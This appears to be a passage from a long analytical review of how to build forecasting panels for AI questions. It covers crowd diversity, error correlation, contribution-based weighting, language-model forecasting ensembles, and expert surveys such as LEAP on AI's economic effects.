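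Only the football task involved predicting the future, and the gain was modest when Keck and Tang scored those forecasts against the actual results. They also didn't observe how people reached their answers, so they can't say whether the two groups used different information, different rules or both. Still, their study is the best evidence among these experiments that cognitive diversity itself can reduce collective error. It also suggests that giving similar people different instructions could be a cheaper remedy than recruiting outsiders.

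### Groups that search and talk

Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021), in *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, tested groups that looked things up and discussed their answers, as many forecasting panels do. They surveyed 193 volunteers on 29 traits, including age, sex, education, political leaning, recent foreign travel and performance on a test of reflective thinking, and used an algorithm to measure how far apart people were on all these traits together. They randomly placed the half of the sample nearest the centre in groups of about 5 or about 25, with either the most similar or the most dissimilar of the other volunteers.

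Each person forecast eight geopolitical questions whose answers nobody yet knew. They first answered from memory, then searched the web and answered again. Next they discussed each question in a group chat, where they had to agree on a joint forecast, and also gave a final private forecast. About six months later, the researchers paid them for accuracy.

Diversity helped the large groups and hurt the small ones. The table shows fitted Brier scores for the core participants' final private forecasts, converted from the paper's 0-to-2 scale to the usual 0-to-1 scale. The combined forecast is the group's median for the large groups and the median of several groups' medians for the small ones.

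| Group | Average individual score | Score of combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 similar people | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| About 25 dissimilar people | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| About 5 similar people | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| About 5 dissimilar people | 0.112 | 0.051 |

The lowest combined score came from several small groups of similar people, which worked separately before the researchers pooled their forecasts. Keeping groups apart prevents one persuasive mistake from reaching everybody. If we take these scores at face value, dividing a panel into separate groups might help more than diversifying it.

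Pescetelli and colleagues suggest that a large mixed group is more likely to include someone who knows an obscure fact that settles a question. For example, a large group of scientists from many fields might include a virologist, but a group of five probably wouldn't. As they acknowledge, this explains why diversity would help only large groups, but not why it would harm small ones. Members of small diverse groups became less equal in accuracy after searching the web, which may partly explain the harm.

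The evidence for the pattern is weak. For large groups, the experiment compared only one conversation among 25 similar people with one among 25 dissimilar people, so an unusually good forecaster in either could produce what looks like an effect of diversity. The researchers predicted that diversity would improve the combined forecast, but not whether it would matter more in large groups or small ones. Neither the overall effect of diversity on the combined forecast nor the difference in that effect between large and small groups was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, a stricter standard used when researchers run many tests. The analysis of individual scores was exploratory. The researchers ran the experiment once and called for a replication.

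Pescetelli and colleagues also found that after people searched the web, those with less similar traits made less correlated forecasts. The correlation between trait distance and forecast correlation was −0.39. Before the search, the similarity of two people's traits didn't predict how correlated their forecasts were. The researchers suspect that people with different profiles found different information online, but they advise caution because they hadn't predicted this result either. If they are right, an organiser who gives every member the same briefing may remove the main benefit of recruiting a varied panel.

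### Political differences

Political disagreement is a more obvious source of opposing biases than age or gender. *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) tested whether people from the same party reinforce one another's mistakes when they talk. Its two online experiments had 2,240 participants, according to the news site Inverse. Republicans and Democrats answered politically charged factual questions and exchanged information only with members of their own party.

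The groups became more accurate after this exchange, and the two parties' beliefs became less polarised even though neither party had contact with the other. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* explains that the participants had a reason to be accurate, and Becker cautions that people who want to stir up controversy may behave differently. The experiments had no politically mixed groups, so they can't show whether mixed groups would have improved more. They do show that politically uniform groups can improve, so a mixed panel's improvement after discussion isn't enough evidence that the mixture helped.

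Communication does not always help, either. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of more centralised communication on a crowd's accuracy depended on how its initial estimates were distributed. The same communication network can therefore improve one set of estimates and worsen another.

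Politically mixed groups face a further difficulty if their members know one another's views. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found in experiments that participants believed people who shared their politics were better at tasks unrelated to politics. Participants were more influenced by these people, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. Members of a mixed panel might therefore ignore the people whose information would be most useful to them.

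The best-known result in favour of political mixing comes from a study of Wikipedia. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred editors' politics from how much each contributed to liberal and conservative articles, and used surveys to check that this matched what editors said about themselves. Teams that balanced liberals and conservatives produced better articles than teams that were uniformly liberal, conservative or moderate. The effect was strongest for political articles but also appeared in science articles.

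The balanced teams had longer and more substantive debates on the articles' discussion pages. They also used Wikipedia's editing policies more, which opponents can use to settle arguments, for example by asking for a source. Shi and colleagues see this as a lesson for designing institutions.

Article quality is a very different measure from forecasting accuracy. The researchers used Wikipedia's own quality ratings, which, Teplitskiy told Nautilus, reflect whether an article is readable, comprehensive, well sourced and pitched at the right level. Editing is also more like searching for a solution than averaging. And because editors chose their articles rather than being randomly assigned to them, the articles that attract both sides may differ in other ways that also improve quality. The study gives some reason to let people with opposing politics examine the same evidence before they forecast,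 but it doesn't show that averaging their forecasts would reduce the error.

### Reading similar or different reasons

An organiser who can't change a panel's membership could still show its members a wider range of arguments. Chen (2023) tested this with 518 members of the public for *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania supervised by Tetlock and Cory Clark. Participants forecast measures of the climate, the economy and armed conflict over one, two and twenty years. They then saw forecasts and reasons from five supposed teammates and could revise their own answers.

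The teammates were fictional, and Chen adapted their contributions from responses by subject experts. Participants were randomly assigned to see either five similar explanations or five different ones. The two sets were matched for length, but the similar one covered at most a quarter as many distinct themes. The thesis therefore tests exposure to different reasons and doesn't test panels whose members really differ.

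Reading diverse rather than similar reasons made no significant difference to the accuracy of one-year forecasts in any of the three subjects. For atmospheric carbon dioxide, participants missed by an average of 4.21 parts per million after reading similar reasons and 4.06 after reading diverse ones. For the US poverty rate, the figures were 0.99 and 1.02 percentage points. For the number of armed conflicts not involving a state, they were 4.41 and 4.15.

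This result is difficult to interpret because participants rarely changed their forecasts, so the intervention had little chance of affecting accuracy. Those who read similar reasons revised 9.7 per cent of their forecasts, and those who read diverse reasons revised 6.7 per cent. The difference was statistically significant, and Chen suggests that people may have conformed when their teammates seemed to agree. Varied arguments may have given them less reason to move in any one direction.

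The carbon dioxide forecasts also show a shared bias. Chen's team had tried to recruit a sample that was representative in gender, education, and social and political outlook. Even so, the participants' average first forecast was 422 parts per million, nearly 4 above the actual figure of 418.22. Their answers clustered at 420 and 425. Chen suspects that the chart of past data was partly responsible, because the highest label on its vertical axis was 425. If so, people with different backgrounds made a similar mistake because they all saw the same chart.

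### What carries over to long-range AI questions

These experiments mostly involved students, paid online participants and other volunteers, who often spent only seconds or minutes on a question. Members of AI panels may have years of relevant training. That training could make their errors more alike than the public's, in which case adding outsiders would help more. But outsiders could also be so much less accurate than trained members that their independence wouldn't compensate. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

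De Oliveira and Nisbett's conditions are still a useful check on a proposed AI panel. An organiser can find out whether nationality or profession predicts people's forecasts by asking for those forecasts, and opinion about AI does differ by region. But the organiser can't tell whether the groups' averages fall on both sides of the truth until the outcome is known. In Todd's review, the AI researchers, superforecasters and members of the public all erred in the same direction, so the average of the three groups' forecasts would have been more accurate than the worst group's and less accurate than the best group's.

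Keck and Tang's method would be easier to try. An organiser could ask half of a panel to extrapolate benchmark trends and the other half to start from a list of tasks that AI systems still fail. These approaches differ from the analysis and intuition used in Keck and Tang's experiments, so an organiser can't infer the size of the benefit from their results. The two halves could also share a mistaken assumption about investment or computing power.

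Long-range forecasts add a problem that none of these studies could address. In Chen's data, the standard deviation of the carbon dioxide forecasts was 3.5 parts per million for one year ahead, 6.5 for two years and 61 for twenty. Recruiting more people will help if most of that extra disagreement is random, but the choice of people matters much more if it reflects different theories of how societies change. Participants made the twenty-year forecasts in 2022, so nobody can score them until 2042.

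## Can forecasters be chosen because their errors differ?

Choosing forecasters by nationality or politics, or assigning them different methods, is an indirect way to get different errors. An organiser with a record of past forecasts can compare errors directly and recruit people who missed on different questions. But people whose errors differ from the panel's may also be less accurate, so the organiser needs to know how much inaccuracy to accept.

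### How much worse can an outsider be?

Suppose an organiser has one forecaster, the insider, and is thinking of averaging that person's forecasts equally with an outsider's. Each person's typical error is their root mean square error, which is the square root of their average squared error over many questions. Let the insider's typical error be 1 and the outsider's be k. The error correlation r is the average product of the two people's errors, divided by the product of their typical errors.

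The error of the mean is half the sum of the two errors. Squaring it and averaging over questions gives:

(1 + k² + 2rk)/4

The insider alone has an expected squared error of 1, so adding the outsider helps when this expression is below 1. That gives the condition:

k² + 2rk < 3, which means k < √(r² + 3) − r

| Error correlation r | Largest useful k | Squared error of the mean if k = 1 | Squared error of the mean if k = 1.2 |
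|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, the outsider's typical error can be up to 73 per cent larger than the insider's before adding the outsider makes the average less accurate. The limit falls to 30 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and to 5 per cent at 0.9. A historian whose errors are 20 per cent larger than an engineer's would therefore improve the average at a correlation of 0.5 but worsen it at 0.9.

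The correlation in this formula, r, includes each person's average error, which a spreadsheet's ordinary correlation subtracts. Suppose two people both guess 10 points too low on average, with independent scatter of 5 points around that average. Their ordinary correlation is zero, but r is 100/125, or 0.8, and the limit on k falls to 1.11. When a whole field's forecasts err in the same direction, as Todd found for recent AI capabilities, the ordinary correlation can make forecasters look independent even though they share a large bias.

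Yes-or-no questions leave even less room for errors to differ. The outcome is 0 or 1, so all forecasts err on the same side of it and r can't be negative. If two forecasters always say 20 or 80 per cent, lean the right way four times in five, and have entirely separate information, their r is still 0.64 and the limit on k is about 1.21.

When the outsider joins a panel of n people and every member counts equally, the condition becomes:

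k² + 2nrk < 2n + 1

Here k and r compare the outsider with the panel's mean instead of with one insider. For a panel of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the limit on k rises to 1.78, because the outsider now has only an eleventh of the weight. The smaller weight also reduces the possible gain. An outsider as accurate as the panel's mean would cut the panel's squared error by 8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for an equally accurate outsider joining a single insider. The limit is also harder to meet than it seems, since a panel's mean is usually more accurate than its typical member.

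### Choosing between candidates

An organiser with several candidates can rank them by a similar calculation. Let S be a candidate's expected squared error, and D the expected squared distance between the candidate's forecast and the mean forecast of the n existing members. The best addition is the candidate with the lowest value of (n + 1)S − nD. The formula comes from applying the diversity prediction theorem to the candidate's forecast and the existing mean, with weights of 1 and n.

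In a panel of ten, a candidate whose squared error is 50 higher than a rival's needs at least 55 more squared distance to make up for it. In a very large panel, the candidate needs only slightly more than 50. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, which allows for biased forecasters and correlated errors, likewise finds that diversity trades off linearly with accuracy in large groups.

Distance from the panel's forecast is not by itself a good reason to choose a forecaster. Someone who copied the panel's forecast and added random noise would raise S and D by equal amounts and make the panel slightly less accurate.

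Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied when a crowd is "wise", meaning that a weighted combination of its forecasts should beat a randomly chosen member. A simple average can fail this test if the random choice favours skilled members, but they prove that some set of weights fixed in advance always passes. They also find that the most useful newcomer is the one who differs most from the existing members. For numerical estimates, errors that tend to go in opposite directions are therefore better than independent errors, as the top row of the table shows.

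The best mix of forecasters depends on the size of the panel. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* models forecasters of different types, where people of the same type are equally accurate and make more similar errors than people of different types. It concludes that the most accurate type should have the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors covary least with each other should dominate a large one.

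A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Specialists' errors have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with one another. Generalists' errors have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 0.2, and the covariance between the two types is 0.1. The best panel of three has two specialists and one generalist. The best panel of 100 has 21 specialists and 79 generalists, with an expected squared error of about 0.20, compared with 0.51 for 100 specialists. Each generalist is much less accurate than a specialist, but averaging across a large panel removes most of the generalists' individual error and does not remove the error that specialists share.

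### Selecting on accuracy alone

All this assumes that the organiser knows the variances and covariances. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, propose a method that ignores correlations. The organiser ranks people by past accuracy, keeps the top three to six, and averages their forecasts equally.

Organizers keep several forecasters on a panel because the best one is hard to identify. For example, the economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, his forecasts ranked 34th on GDP growth and 32nd on inflation.

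Mannes and colleagues tested the method on 40 sets of laboratory data, with nearly 1,400 participants, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators from 1969 to 2009. Small crowds consistently beat the top-ranked individual, and they did as well as or better than the whole crowd.

A small crowd can match a large one because extra people add little when errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, going from five equally accurate people to 50 cuts the expected squared error by only 15 per cent, so five selected people match the full 50 if their individual squared errors are 15 per cent lower. But choosing people for accuracy, without checking how their errors correlate, may pick five who used the same successful method. If their errors correlate at 0.7, their individual squared errors must be about a third lower to match the 50.

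According to Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll recommends using a small, select crowd when there are perhaps 30 to 100 people whose past performance can be ranked. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) also supports small, select crowds. It finds that superforecasters keep their advantage in both prediction markets and polls, and that the two systems work equally well for identifying elite forecasters.

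### Selecting on contribution

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure how much each person improves the group's forecasts. They score the crowd's mean forecast on each resolved question, then remove one person and score the mean again. That person's contribution is the average difference between the two scores over the questions they answered. Budescu and Chen then discard everyone whose contribution isn't positive and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

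The ten FrontierMath forecasters from the beginning illustrate this. Their mean of 20 per cent scored 0.64 when the answer turned out to be yes. Without the member who said 35 per cent, the score would have been 0.667, so that person improved it by 0.027. Without one of the members who said 10 per cent, it would have been 0.622, so that person worsened it by 0.018. If the answer had been no, the signs would have been reversed, which is why the method needs many questions.

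A person's contribution is positive exactly when they meet the condition for joining the rest of the panel. The organiser therefore gets one number per person that combines accuracy and error correlation, without estimating a correlation for every pair. Contributions are largest when the person is right and the crowd is wrong. They are close to zero on questions that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong.

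Budescu and Chen tested the method on volunteers who forecast 104 current events on a public website. They calculated the weights for each event using only the other 103 events. The table shows their scores converted to Brier scores.

| Method | Forecasters used | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, everyone | 1,233 | 0.164 |
| Equal weights, people with at least 10 events | 420 | 0.163 |
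| Equal weights, positive contributors | 220 | 0.135 |
| Contribution weights, positive contributors | 220 | 0.117 |
| Past-accuracy weights, people with at least 10 events | 420 | 0.227 |
| Past-accuracy weights, most accurate | 220 | 0.199 |

Weights based on past accuracy did worse than equal weights. Budescu and Chen argue that a few extreme forecasts can distort an individual's score. The volunteers also chose which events to forecast, so someone who chose easy ones could look skilled. Measuring people against the crowd on the same events reduces this problem. An AI panel wouldn't have it if everyone answered the same questions.

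The contribution weights also improved the average score on 90 later events, from 0.164 to 0.121, and beat equal weights on 71 of them. The score worsened in one field, economics, from 0.163 to 0.214 over 16 events.

In a second study, Budescu and Chen used professional forecasts of European inflation from the European Central Bank's survey, covering 1999 to 2011. They updated the weights each year using earlier results. On their scale, a perfect forecast scores 100, and spreading probability equally over the seven possible ranges scores about 57.1. Equal weights scored 57.9 and contribution weights 61.0. An equal average of the six top contributors scored 62.6, but this probably overstates how well the method works, because they found the best number of people by trying every size on the same data.

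Of the 76 economists who made at least ten inflation forecasts, 20 scored above the 57.1 baseline and contributed positively to the group. Another 15 scored below the baseline, averaging 51.0, but still contributed positively overall. An organiser who selected on individual accuracy would have rejected these 15. They are the best evidence from human forecasters in these studies that a weak forecaster can strengthen a group, though Budescu and Chen found that some of them did well early and others late.

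The method had almost no expertise to draw on in the GDP growth forecasts. Neither equal weights nor contribution weights beat the uninformed baseline. According to a summary from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research team, the method works best when the crowd contains some expertise.

These results don't settle whether an organiser should select on accuracy or contribution. Budescu and Chen compared their method with weighting 220 or 420 people by accuracy, which is very different from averaging the best three to six. In their data, choosing whom to include mattered more than adjusting the weights of those who remained, and they attribute about 60 per cent of the improvement in the first study to that choice. In the inflation data, equal weights beat contribution weights once fewer than 16 contributors remained. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied contribution weights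 to a geopolitical tournament that lasted several years and had far more resolved questions than an AI panel usually has.

### Why experts miss together

An organiser can infer little about a candidate's future errors from their background without understanding where shared errors come from. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model a judge as someone who combines several cues, or pieces of evidence, into one estimate. In their model, five factors determine how closely two judges' estimates agree. Two describe the environment (the number of cues and how strongly they correlate), and three describe the judges (how much they differentiate between cues, how much weight they attach to each, and how unreliable they are).

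Broomell and Budescu report that the correlation among the cues is central. In a simplified version of their set-up, all cues vary equally and every pair correlates at 0.5. Two people who share no sources then agree more as each uses more cues. Their estimates correlate at 0.5 if each relies on one cue, 0.67 if each averages two, and 0.91 if each averages ten.

Many cues about AI rise together, including benchmark scores, spending on data centres and the revenue of AI companies. If a single boom drives these trends, a forecaster who follows benchmarks and one who follows investment could make very similar forecasts despite their different methods. Recruiting someone who uses different evidence helps most when that evidence can move independently of these trends. One example is records of how long firms took to reorganise around earlier technologies.

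In the model, estimates can agree without shared error. Two excellent forecasters will agree because both are close to the truth.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Suppose an organiser has 20 resolved questions and finds that two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.5. The standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the largest acceptable k could be anywhere from 1.66 down to 1.13. With 100 questions, the interval narrows to 0.34 to 0.63, and the range for the largest acceptable k narrows to 1.43 down to 1.21.

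The more pairs an organiser searches for low correlation, the more likely the choice is to reflect luck. A panel of 30 has 435 pairs. Even if the true correlation between errors were 0.5 for every pair, some pair would probably appear almost uncorrelated over 20 questions. When there are fewer questions than members, it is nearly always possible to weight the members' forecasts to match every past outcome exactly, even if the forecasts were random numbers.

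Equal weights avoid these errors, and they usually give up little. The best weight for the outsider in a pair is:

(1 − rk)/(1 + k² − 2rk)

With k = 1.2 and r = 0.5, the best weight is 0.32, which gives a squared error of 0.87. Equal weights give 0.91, only about 4 per cent worse. An organiser could instead estimate the weight from past questions, but with 20 questions the estimate would typically be off by 0.19, slightly more than the 0.18 by which equal weights miss. The organiser would need roughly two dozen questions before estimation could be expected to do better than equal weights.

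A panel of 30 has 29 weights to estimate instead of one. If perfect weights offered the same proportional gain, the organiser would need more than 600 questions to break even. This rough calculation assumes the questions are independent, and real questions about AI often aren't. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* likewise advises that a simple average is reasonable when the organiser knows little about the judges.

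The formula also gives a forecaster a negative weight when rk is greater than 1, which means the organiser should move the combined forecast away from that person's. A forecaster with a k of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8 would get a weight of about −0.24. This can make statistical sense if the person tends to exaggerate a mistake that a better forecaster also makes. But it depends heavily on a precise estimate of r, and few people would join a panel knowing their forecasts would be used this way.

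### Two tests with language models

Correlations are much easier to measure when the forecasters are AI language models, because a researcher can ask every model the same questions more than once, as two 2026 studies did.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions that resolved between May and July 2025. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained further on forecasting questions. Each model received research material and made three forecasts per question. To find the best way to divide five forecasts among the models, the researchers scored all 101 possible teams in which no model supplied more than three.

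The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Aitchison and colleagues measured how much each model mattered by excluding it and finding the best team without it. On a scale where always saying 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, excluding Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Excluding the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and excluding Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok ranked third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models.

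The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Aitchison and colleagues selected the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they gave no confidence intervals. They regard the order of the models as robust and the exact differences between them as indicative, but a single question could change even the order. If the four other forecasts in a team were 5 per cent, Grok's was 95 per cent, and the event happened, including Grok would raise the mean from 5 to 23 per cent. On this scoring rule, that question would add about 1.9 points to the team's average over 113 questions, which is more than Grok's measured advantage.

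They also measure diversity by the distance between forecasts, which doesn't show whether errors are independent. All four researchers work for Mantic, a forecasting company, and their own trained model made up the largest share of the best team. This is a reason to test the result on new questions, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured errors directly. He asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and told them not to search the internet. He used 160 older questions to learn how to combine the models. He then tested the combination on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers.

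Logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability, had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain mean. Douven found that the size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its individual accuracy ranking. He concludes that the regression uses differences between the models' errors and doesn't just favor the best models.

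With 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 0.52. Nine of the weights were negative. Douven compared independence with the absolute size of the weights, so a model could count as important because the regression moved the forecast away from its answer. A large absolute weight therefore doesn't show that a model's forecasts belong in an average.

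Most of the improvement in Brier score, from 0.313 for the plain mean to 0.241 for the regression, could also have come simply from making the forecasts less extreme. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, which is already better than the plain mean. One formula Douven recovered uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's probabilities and can only give answers between 27 and 73 per cent, and it scored 0.243. The regression did do more than make forecasts less extreme, since it was better than the mean at giving true statements higher probabilities than false ones. But it scored better than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions.

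Some models may also have seen the answers to Douven's older questions in training, so the regression's weights may partly reflect errors that memorisation had altered. He recommends using 200 to 300 uncontaminated questions in future.

### Would this work for a human AI panel?

Budescu and Chen's 15 economists provide some human evidence for the same mechanism. Douven also cites research in which human groups with less correlated judgments were more accurate, even after accounting for their members' average accuracy. So the principle probably applies to human panels too, but a panel forecasting AI can seldom supply enough data to select individual members this way.

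People answer fewer questions than language models do. The volunteers in Budescu and Chen's first study forecast 10.4 events each on average, and only about a third reached the minimum of ten. AI questions that resolve quickly also tend to be about benchmarks, product releases and revenue. If one unexpected speed-up in AI progress decides 20 of them, the organiser learns much less than from 20 independent questions.

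A good record on those questions may not transfer to the ones the organiser cares about. In the European survey, 41 per cent of the economists contributed positively on only one of inflation and GDP growth. Those two subjects are more closely related than next year's benchmark scores and the effects of AI on employment in 2040.

The field and its forecasters also change. Budescu and Chen simulated 60 events in which the evidence that mattered changed every 20 events. The share of positive contributors who attended only to the newly relevant evidence rose from about a third to 40 or 45 per cent. The weights adapted only modestly, and an AI panel could easily wait years for 20 comparable outcomes.

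Recent AI forecasts show how the method could mislead. Most groups in Todd's review underestimated capabilities, so anyone who habitually forecast higher would have had a positive contribution. Some of those people understood what was driving progress, and others may just be optimists. An organiser can't use the record to tell them apart until progress slows on some questions. By then, an organiser who had kept only the positive contributors would have removed the people most likely to expect the slowdown.

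Budescu and Chen suggest a more cautious way to use a short record. The organiser starts with equal weights and lets past contributions count for more as questions resolve. People whose weight falls to zero keep forecasting and can regain weight later. An AI panel could do this and exclude only people who have been clearly inaccurate over many questions.

Correlations between groups are also easier to estimate than correlations between individuals. A panel of 15 engineers and 15 economists has 435 pairs, but the organiser could estimate just three averages: the correlation among engineers, among economists, and between the two professions. Those averages would still be uncertain, because every pair faced the same few events, but the organiser would no longer be choosing from hundreds of estimates, some of which look good by chance. The organiser could then use the three averages in the earlier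 calculation for two camps to see whether recruiting more economists would help.

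## Do economists, computer scientists and superforecasters disagree about AI?

Comparing engineers' errors with economists' errors is worthwhile only if the two professions make different forecasts. An organiser can check this before any question resolves. If engineers forecast a on average, economists forecast b, and the outcome is θ, the difference between their average errors is:

(a − θ) − (b − θ) = a − b

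If two professions give the same average forecast on every question, they also have the same average error, because both are measured against the same outcome. Combining them therefore can't reduce the bias they share.

### How LEAP chooses and questions its members

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three surveys. The table counts everyone who completed at least one of those surveys.

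| Group | Where LEAP mainly found them | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers | 76 |
| Economists | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of leading US economists, conferences on AI | 68 |
| AI industry | Contributors to leading models, staff of heavily funded AI companies | 76 |
| AI policy | Research staff of think tanks and similar institutions | 119 |
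| Superforecasters | A list kept by the company Good Judgment Inc. | 60 |
| Public | Mostly engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies | 1,400 |

LEAP classifies experts by their current employer, so a highly cited computer scientist who works for an AI company counts as an industry expert. Members of some groups therefore share much of the same training.

Each survey has five or six questions. Some ask for the probability of an event. Others ask for a quantity, and members give the values they think the outcome has a 25, 50 and 75 per cent chance of falling below. A few ask for a single estimate, sometimes of what LEAP's own members will later say. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they answer every survey, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90.

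### Wide disagreement, but not between professions

The table shows some of the forecasts LEAP collected in 2025. All figures are percentages.

| Question | Expert median | Middle half of experts | Other medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20 | 10–40 | Superforecasters 8, public 12 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18 | 9–30 | Public 10 |
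| Sales of recently approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25 | 10–50 | Superforecasters 45, public 15 |

Experts disagreed just as widely about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Their median probability was 60 per cent, but a quarter of them said 30 or less and another quarter said 81 or more. Forecasts within the other groups also varied widely. On self-driving cars, the middle half of superforecasters' forecasts ranged from 3 to 25 per cent, and the middle half of the public's from 5 to 29.

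Differences between professions explain very little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts, from 14 questions, where either a higher or a lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. They compared every pair of the four expert groups on each forecast, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about 20.

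With 70 people in each of two groups, a test like this would detect a gap of half a standard deviation about four times in five, though it could miss smaller gaps. If gaps of half a standard deviation were common, far more than 8 per cent of the comparisons would have been significant. A rate of 8 per cent is about what one would expect if every pair of professions differed by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation, or if one comparison in 27 involved a gap of half a standard deviation and the rest involved none. By de Oliveira and Nisbett's conditions, mixing the four professions would bring little benefit when the gaps are this small.

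Superforecasters differ from the experts somewhat more. They expected significantly less progress than experts on 26 per cent of the forecasts and significantly more on 4 per cent. Even so, a randomly chosen expert expected faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster only about 55 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This rose to nearly 70 per cent for self-driving cars in 2030. Superforecasters were less cautious than experts, however, in their forecast for AI-discovered drugs.

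None of this shows whose forecasts were right. The median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but according to Todd's figures, AI had passed that score by September 2026.

### Forecasts of growth and work

LEAP's early questions were mostly about what AI systems can do and how widely people use them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about the wider US economy, where one might expect economists to forecast differently from the other groups. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

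Participants read three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI could do, not how widely it is used. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast economic outcomes overall and under each scenario.

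The groups gave similar probabilities. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 and the rapid one 14.0. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 per cent and the public 18.1. Economists differed from each other much more than the groups did, and the middle half of their estimates for the slow scenario ranged from 17 to 60 per cent.

The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2045–2049 and of labour force participation in 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6 per cent in early 2025.

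| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, if rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.5 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| AI specialists | 3.0 | 5.3 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 4.0 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| Public | 2.8 | 4.5 | 60.0 | 57.7 |

The clearest difference between professions is over long-run growth after rapid AI progress, which AI specialists expect to be 1.8 percentage points higher than economists do. The gap almost disappears for growth up to 2030 under rapid progress, where the four groups' medians range only from 3.3 to 3.7 per cent, while the middle half of economists' forecasts ranges from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent. Over the same period, the median economist expects growth of 2.0 per cent under slow progress and 2.6 per cent under moderate progress.

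### What economists disagree about

Two economists may forecast different growth because one thinks rapid AI progress is more likely, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Cunningham (2025) attributed the wider debate mainly to different views of AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting the total variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts.

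The researchers started with each economist's uncertainty about growth up to 2030. Each economist gave a low, a middle and a high figure, once overall and once assuming rapid progress. The researchers then fitted a normal curve to each set of three figures.

Next they worked out what each economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. If p is the economist's probability of rapid progress, r the growth expected in that case, and s the growth expected otherwise, the overall expectation is:

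pr + (1 − p)s

If someone gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expects growth of 3.5 per cent if it happens and 2.5 per cent overall, they must expect 2.25 per cent if it doesn't. A similar equation gives the variance. These calculations gave impossible results for 11 to 21 per cent of economists, depending on the question, because their answers contradicted one another or the curves fitted to those answers matched them badly. Karger and colleagues removed these cases.

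They then pooled the curves. This is like drawing a scenario at random according to the economists' average probabilities, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's curve for that scenario. The total variance is the variance of outcomes drawn this way.

The last step uses the law of total variance, under which a population's variance equals the average variance within its groups plus the variance of the groups' means. Karger and colleagues applied it first to scenarios and then to the economists within them. The table shows each part as a percentage of the total variance.

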